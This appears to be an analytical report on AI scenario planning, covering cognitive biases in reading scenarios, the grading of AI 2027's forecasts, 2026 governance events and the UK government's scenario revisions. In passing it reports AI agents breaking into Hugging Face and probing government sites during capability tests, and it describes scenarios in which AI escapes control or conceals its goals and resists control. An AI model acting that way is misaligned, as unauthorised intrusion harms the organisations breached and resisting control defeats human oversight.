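An analyst can sometimes estimate how likely an outcome is by counting how often it happened in similar cases, without tracing the paths that lead to it. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Teton Dam in Idaho, which collapsed in 1976. Its engineers had been certain that they had solved every serious problem that arose during construction. Engineers did not usually calculate a probability of failure for new dams, although about one in 300 failed when the reservoir first filled. That rate would have been a better guide than the engineers' confidence, even though it doesn't show how a dam might fail. AI governance has few such counts, but forecasters could count how often new regulators in other industries failed to recruit the specialists they needed.

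### Whether several scenarios correct the judgement

People who recommend sets of scenarios hope that each story will reduce how much readers are swayed by the others, and there is some evidence that this works. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a 1982 experiment in which the psychologist Craig Anderson showed people records of firefighters' willingness to take risks and their performance. Some people explained why risk-takers would make better firefighters, and others why they would make worse ones. Anderson then told them that he had invented the records. People who had written one explanation still tended to believe in a stronger relationship than people who had written none. Explaining the opposite relationship as well reduced the bias significantly, but people still leaned towards whatever they had explained first.

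Experiments by Hirt and Markman (1995) on predicting sports results suggest that the second explanation does not have to be for the opposite outcome. Explaining any plausible alternative may be enough to make people reconsider, but explaining an implausible one is not. This is a problem when one scenario in a set is much more convincing than the others. Shell's planners relied on such an imbalance when they wrote their B family.

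Litchfield and Fan ran two experiments about a fast-food manager who complains that her employees steal food because they are lazy. Participants had to suggest what might be going on. Those who gave several explanations produced more detailed alternatives than those who gave one, and were more willing to delay action and look for information. However, some also seemed to feel that having several good explanations meant they did not need more data, and a minister given five scenarios could easily feel the same.

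Litchfield and Fan noted in 2007 that there were few rigorous studies of scenario planning itself. In one they cited, Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that working with several scenarios widened the ranges people gave for uncertain quantities. That is usually an improvement, because people set such ranges far too narrowly. In the experiments that Slovic and colleagues summarise, between 20 and 50 percent of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2 percent. But a wider range can still miss the true value, for example if all the scenarios share a false assumption.

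Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning reduced framing effects, in which people's choices depend on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) tested experts on long-range investments in their own field. The experts judged an investment more favourably after a scenario in which it did well, and less favourably after one in which it did badly. The researchers did not find that scenarios consistently raised or lowered the experts' confidence. Using several scenarios led the experts to favour more flexible investments.

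These results conflict less than they seem to, because reading one scenario makes people judge it more likely, while reading several can make them less sure of themselves and more interested in keeping their options open. Both findings support using scenarios to design a flexible policy, such as the staged plan that starts with light rules. They do not show that people who have read a set of scenarios can accurately judge how likely each one is.

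Some training in scenarios does seem to improve forecasts. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a forecasting tournament in which participants had less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. Collins calls the training a rare exception to the generally weak evidence that teaching people about their biases helps. But the scenario course also taught forecasters to examine their assumptions, look for the main drivers, consider the best and worst cases, and make sure that their probabilities added up to 100 percent. This last step directly prevents the error in Tetlock's exercises, so the benefit cannot be credited to the scenarios alone.

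### Presenting a set of scenarios

The experiments concern floods, cars, firefighters and diplomatic crises. It is reasonable to infer that readers of AI scenarios make the same errors, and the AI Futures Project suspects that its own writing leads readers to make them. The effect could be larger for AI, because an AI scenario can run to dozens of pages, while the forecasters in Istanbul read one sentence. It could also be smaller, because many readers already know the story. Tversky and Kahneman found a weaker effect when they added a dramatic rise in oil prices to a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption. The average estimate rose only from 0.22 to 0.36 percent, perhaps because anyone who thinks of such a fall already thinks of high prices. Many readers have already heard of an AI that escapes human control, so another story about one may not change their estimate much.

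A warning at the front of the report is the easiest safeguard to add and probably the weakest. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and on judging their own certainty, then said how sure they were of their answers to factual questions. They still gave odds of 50 to 1 or better on about a third of the questions. At least 98 percent of those answers should have been right, but only 83 percent were.

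Giving every scenario equal detail has better support, at least indirectly. According to *Support Theory*, detail about one possibility raises its judged probability and detail about the alternatives lowers it, so equal detail should reduce the distortion. But how the possibilities are divided may matter more than how much detail each one gets. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the branches of the fault tree had only small effects, whereas splitting a branch in two made it seem more important. Scenario writers should therefore worry more about how many stories end the same way than about giving each story the same number of pages. If four scenarios end in disaster and one does not, readers should judge the overall chance of disaster before they look at the four versions.

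Adding a "none of these" category does little on its own. The fault tree already had one, and the instructions stated that the named categories probably did not cover everything, but people still missed about two thirds of what belonged in it. People underestimate this category because they cannot think of what it contains, so scenario writers should fill it with examples. For the audit question, these could be futures that the two audit stories leave out, such as a law that a court strikes down. The examples should be ordinary, given how people react to unusual ones. Broad categories like FRI's slow, moderate and rapid progress leave no leftover category to neglect, but they lack the detail that makes a scenario useful for planning.

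The best numbers are for a measure that few scenario builders use, which is to ask people to count cases and to judge the parts before the whole. Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions of the heart attack question on students without training in statistics:

| How they asked the question | Students | Gave the combination a higher number |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage with a heart attack, then percentage over 55 with a heart attack | 147 | 65% |
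| The same, but with the percentage over 55 asked before the combination | 159 | 31% |
| Number of men out of 100 | 117 | 25% |
| Number of men out of 100, with the number over 55 asked before the combination | 360 | 11% |

For the audit story, people would estimate how many of 100 possible versions of the next few years include a serious AI accident by 2028, how many include the passage of an audit law, and how many include both. The third number cannot be larger than either of the first two, and most people notice this when they have to write down all three. The improvement may be smaller than in the health survey, because the men in that survey could be real people, whereas the 100 futures are imaginary. The method also only makes the numbers consistent with each other, so all three could still be much too high.

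Readers can also write down their estimates before they open the report. The closest evidence is another part of Anderson's experiment, in which people described both possible relationships between risk and firefighting before they saw any records. This worked as well as explaining the opposite relationship afterwards. But these people had thought about the alternatives, so writing down a number alone probably does not prevent the bias. It does let readers see how far their estimate has moved and ask which new fact changed it. If they learned that developers pay several times what the agency can, the change may be justified. If they cannot name anything they learned, they have good reason to return to their first estimate.

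The same idea could provide the missing test for AI scenarios. Researchers could randomly split a panel into three groups and ask everyone how likely it is that audits of AI developers will find almost nothing by 2030. The first group would see only the question, the second would also read a list of the facts in the audit story, and the third would read the story itself before answering. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the facts change the estimates, and comparing the last two would show what the storytelling adds. FRI's panel of 339 experts could supply 113 people for each group, about twice as many as in each of Tversky and Kahneman's groups in Istanbul.

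## What happened to scenarios after publication

The AI Futures Project says its goal for *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, and it wanted the predictions to be concrete enough for people to see years later who had been right. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write the scenario, made a first check of their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

### The grades for 2025

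Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a pace for each number in the story. A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation roughly illustrates the method. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. Companies in the story reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI did not reach that level until October, so a rise that took two months in the story took about six in reality.

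Overall, they put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Individual predictions did better or worse:

| Prediction for 2025 | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June | October |
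| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. A plain average of all 15 numerical predictions gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not think computing power deserved nearly half the weight, so they preferred to group the predictions by category first, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Their method gave the lowest figure of the three, so self-grading does not seem to have inflated the result. In July 2026 they revised their estimate upwards, towards 75 percent.

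Some of the grades rest on weak measurements. METR estimates the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model behind the scenario. But the published graph of that prediction contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times the pace it showed. A strict grader would use the published curve because that is what readers saw.

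The prediction about "uplift", the speed-up that AI gives to AI companies' own software research, scored worst because the authors now think they overestimated uplift in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of that year is about the same as their original estimate for the start. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that they had mainly changed their minds about the level of uplift, and less about how fast it was growing. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog called the grade arguably too harsh. Better data might settle this, but the available studies have conflicting results. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, while Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up in coding in a company survey.

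Outsiders have done less grading, and the discussion at Second Thoughts used the authors' own scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers a useful comparison, although Epoch wrote it with the AI Futures Project. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents to the survey it analyses expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81, and that they predicted only about half of the leading companies' combined revenue. So *AI 2027* was too optimistic about coding tests, like other forecasts of the time, but closer on revenue.

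*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is an outsider's assessment of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, the grader found three on track, two open, two too early to judge and one clearly wrong. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade, and the grader thinks this undermines the essay's geopolitical argument more than people have noticed. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. This makes the grading stricter, because the standard is harder to shift later.

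A slower pace also changes the dates in the rest of *AI 2027*. The story's takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, runs from January to December 2027. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 become about 32, so the takeoff would start in December 2027 and end in about May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then shift this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. At 75 percent of the predicted pace, the range before that adjustment would be August 2027 to late 2028.

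Election dates stay fixed even if AI progress is slower than predicted. *AI 2027* places its committee vote in October 2027, 30 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the vote would take place in February 2029, a few weeks after the next presidential inauguration. A different president might appoint a different committee, or none. The scenario's political story could therefore be wrong even if its technical forecast were right about everything except speed.

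### What governments and companies did in 2026

The 65 percent figure covers test scores, money and computing power, but almost nothing about institutions. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the descriptive parts of the story separately and found most of them on pace. Some of these were easy to get right, and they admit that the passage on how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. Others are too vague to grade firmly. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gave the claim that companies "frequently" update their models a B or B-minus, because the authors never defined the word. Another pointed out that nobody can yet grade the story's claims about whether models share their developers' goals.

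The error that matters most for governance is in this descriptive part, so it does not affect the 65 percent figure. In *AI 2027*, one committee can set the pace for the whole country only because OpenBrain has a long lead, but the scenario's authors now estimate the real lead at zero to two months. A reader objected that even this estimate was too simple, since different companies were ahead in different areas.

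OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) described a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In late September, the Associated Press reported a wider pause at OpenAI (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*).

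Governments also acted. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Four days later, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which an Associated Press headline called an accord to "self-police" AI development. No court can enforce it. In Europe, the AI Act passed in 2024 allowed the European Commission to start enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, an amending law postponed the duties on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

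The table sets these events beside *AI 2027* and the five openings by Özcan and colleagues at CFG:

| | *AI 2027* | CFG's scenarios | By 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in training | None in 2026; a committee votes on one in October 2027 | No developer pauses training by the end of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training; OpenAI later announces a wider pause |
| Washington and the companies | The Defense Department quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026 | A secret joint project (Arms Race), or officials on company boards by early 2027 (Take-off) | Six companies sign a voluntary accord |
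| The US and China | China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and plans to steal an American model | Secret rival projects (Arms Race), or fading talk of an arms race (The Plateau) | An incident channel and a dialogue |
| The EU | No role in 2026 | Large public data centres open in early 2026 (Big AI) | New powers over general-purpose models; a delay for high-risk uses |

Pauses came earlier than in either *AI 2027* or CFG's Diplomacy scenario. In the Diplomacy scenario, the American president asks companies to stop releasing new systems after a model escapes in late 2027, and no major company calls for a pause in development until February 2029. In reality, two leading developers stopped some of their own training in the summer of 2026, although AI had advanced more slowly than in *AI 2027*. These pauses were much smaller than the slowdown in *AI 2027*. They lasted weeks and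 covered only certain kinds of training, and the companies could end them whenever they chose.

Some of the predictions are impossible to check because they concern secrets. In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department "quietly" expands its contracts in late 2026, which is not over yet. In *Arms Race*, only about 200 people know about the American project, and both the government and the companies deny that it exists, so the public record might look the same whether or not there is such a project. China's new research zone in *AI 2027* is easier to check because satellites could photograph it. It would hold the country's largest data centre, next to a nuclear power plant.

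With five scenarios to choose from, it is easy to find one that resembles the news. Diplomacy seems a good candidate because it includes an escaped AI, a hotline between the American and Chinese presidents, and growing cooperation. But if each scenario had a 30 percent chance of resembling some event, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent.

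The hotline is also weak evidence for Diplomacy, because countries in an arms race set up hotlines too, as the US and the Soviet Union did in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. If a hotline had a 60 percent chance of appearing on the Diplomacy path and a 40 percent chance on the Arms Race path, someone who had considered the two paths equally likely should raise the chance of Diplomacy only from 50 to 60 percent. In Diplomacy, the UK and Canada also host a summit in September 2026 to which China is not formally invited, whereas the real agreement that month came from a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents.

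The White House accord resembles the voluntary pledge in the second audit story told at the start, and could lead to the same weak audits. It could also be a step towards a law. The forecasting question was whether a developer would face *binding* outside audit by 2030, and a voluntary accord leaves that open.

### How readers turned the most likely year into a deadline

On the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026), Lifland says that the timeline in *AI 2027* was close to lead author Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, but that his median had moved later by the time they published. The whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Lifland adds that a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely.

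Scott Alexander, one of the authors, disclosed this at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile" fast scenario, meaning he thought there was roughly a one in five chance that things would go at least that fast. This is probably the most useful guidance on how to read *AI 2027*, but it appeared on a different website from the scenario itself.

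The most likely year can be much earlier than the median, the date by which an event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI these chances:

| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of having arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 12% | 32% |
| 2029 | 10% | 42% |
| 2030 | 8% | 50% |
| Later or never | 50% | |

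This forecaster's most likely year for AGI is 2027, but their median is the end of 2030, and they think there is an 80 percent chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027. A newspaper that compared the "2027" from one article with the "2030" from the next would report a three-year delay, even though the forecast had not changed.

Journalists misreported the timeline forecasts behind AI 2027. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the AI Futures Project added a note to the top of the scenario saying that its authors did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 was their most likely year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. The confusion continued, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed the errors by outlet in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They object that the Guardian, Inc and the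 Daily Mirror presented them as having been confident about 2027, and that several papers, including the Washington Post and the Independent, compared their old most likely year with a new median.

Lifland and colleagues accept part of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. Lifland and Kokotajlo write that their timelines lengthened during 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The newspapers were therefore right to report a delay, but comparing a most likely year with a median made it look larger.

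The story format of *AI 2027* probably made the misreading worse. *Inference Magazine*'s review recommends reading the AI Futures Project's story both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction meant to persuade. Each event in a story needs a single date, and readers who remember only the title will remember 2027.

### RCP8.5 and business as usual

Climate researchers had a similar problem with the scenario RCP8.5, one of four greenhouse gas pathways that modellers prepared for the IPCC's 2013–14 assessment. The number stands for 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre in 2100. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters explained in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that RCP8.5's creators meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. But many researchers, journalists and policymakers presented it as what would happen if the world carried on as before.

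It was easy to mistake RCP8.5 for the default because the modellers gave the four pathways no probabilities and built only this one as a baseline without climate policy. Hausfather and Peters argued that reaching it would generally take a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which exceeds some estimates of recoverable coal. They thought existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming by the end of the century, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They wanted researchers to keep using the scenario but label it as an unlikely worst case.

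Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the use of RCP8.5 the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They calculated that total global carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of the pathway's. They also found that RCP8.5 best matched the emissions expected up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the second result depended on uncertain land-use emissions, and that projected fossil fuel emissions were well below the pathway's.

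The early match with RCP8.5 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four pathways had barely separated by 2020. A world heading for a much milder outcome would also have been close to RCP8.5 at that point. The argument about risk is a stronger defence. Someone designing a sea wall needs to know what a very bad outcome would look like, and even moderate emissions could cause more warming than expected, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate and the carbon cycle will respond.

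The same caution applies to the grades for *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project notes that its forecast relies heavily on extending existing trends through 2026, but depends on AI speeding up its own development from 2027. A good grade for 2025 is therefore evidence for the trend-based forecast, but little evidence for the acceleration or either ending.

The two cases also complicate the argument over whether to give scenarios probabilities. RCP8.5 was published without a probability, and readers assumed one that was far too high. *AI 2027* included medians, but many readers still took the title as the forecast. Publishing a probability helps only if people see it, so it needs to be next to the scenario's name, where journalists will copy both.

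### What changed between the two British editions

Few scenario builders publish a list of what they changed in a later edition. GO-Science did so in an annex to its 2026 set, where the scores again run from 1 to 5:

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access raised from 1 to 2; adoption lowered from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability lowered from 3 to 1; more about the benefits of open models |
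| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety lowered from 4 to 1; cooperation lowered from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth takes its place |

(The annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, but the scenario itself gives it a 3.)

Some of these changes correct the earlier stories. GO-Science raised the level of AI adoption in the scenario about lost jobs because many companies would have to use AI before it could displace so many workers, which the 2023 version had apparently overlooked. Other changes reflect three years of progress. The office dropped the name "AI Disappoints" because it judged that AI was unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", even if the highest capabilities took longer to arrive. It made this judgement even though the document excludes likelihood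 from its scope.

The new capability scale is relative to 2026, so a score lower than the original does not always mean weaker AI. Open Frontier's score fell from 3 to 1 because GO-Science now presents the scenario as a slowdown from the current trend.

Augmented Growth is the only scenario with entirely new themes. In it, AI can do most of the work of a remote employee by 2030, but people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear, and the economy booms. The 2023 set had no largely benign future, and GO-Science added this one to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The 2026 set still leaves out new UK policy, so the good outcome depends on other factors. Britain's allies agree on safety standards, although it is hard to confirm that countries comply with them. Legal limits, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people in their jobs.

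The new scenario fills a gap, but it could mislead a department in a new way. Things go well in it without new action from the British government, so an official might conclude that waiting is safe. The department would need to ask how much of the boom depends on other countries' decisions, and what Britain would do if those countries decided differently.

The merger also reduced the number of scenarios about AI systems whose goals differ from those of their developers. Two of the five scenarios dealt with this in 2023, and now only Take-Off makes it a central theme. GO-Science merged the two because they overlapped, and gives no sign of thinking that the danger has halved. The new version defines the danger more clearly, with AI systems that conceal their goals and resist control. But a reader who gave each scenario a 20 percent chance would see the risk fall from 40 to 20 percent.

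### Looking for a policy that changed

GO-Science reports that departments have widely used its 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. It does not name a policy that changed as a result. This is evidence that departments were interested in the scenarios, and probably that they held workshops on them, but not that the scenarios influenced a decision.

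The evidence for *AI 2027* is similar. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it in a New York Times interview with Ross Douthat in May 2025. Few scenarios reach anyone so senior, but his having read it does not show that he acted on it. The events of 2026 do not show its influence either. OpenAI and Anthropic had a more immediate reason to pause training, because their own models had just broken into other organisations' systems.

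Showing that a scenario changed a policy requires a specific decision, a record that the people who made it used the scenario, and some reason to think they would otherwise have decided differently. A case from outside scenario planning comes unusually close to meeting this standard. In *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that in June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. A few days later, Reagan asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, after further review, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

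The film led Reagan to ask a question, and his officials looked for the answer in the real computer systems. The film did not persuade him that such an attack was likely. A scenario about an AI agency that cannot hire examiners could be useful in the same way if it led a minister to ask how many examiners the agency had.

Influence is harder to trace when a scenario changes how people think over several years. In 1991 and 1992, South African politicians, economists and business people wrote the Mont Fleur scenarios about the country's transition from apartheid. In one scenario, Icarus, a popular new government spends too much and then crashes. Trevor Manuel, who took part and later became finance minister, told Glennifer Gillespie for *The Footprints of Mont Fleur* (2004) that he had internalised the scenarios, but that they had not led directly to the government's later economic plan. His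 account is good evidence that they influenced him, though he might have adopted cautious budgets anyway.

The British AI scenarios may have had an effect even though there is no documented case of one. Civil servants' advice to ministers is usually confidential, and a stress test that finds nothing wrong leaves the policy unchanged. GO-Science could still collect better evidence with little effort. Before a stress test, a department could write down its policy and what it expects the test to find. Afterwards, it could record what it changed and which scenario prompted the change, or that it changed nothing. After twenty such tests, the office would know which of its five scenarios had led to any changes.
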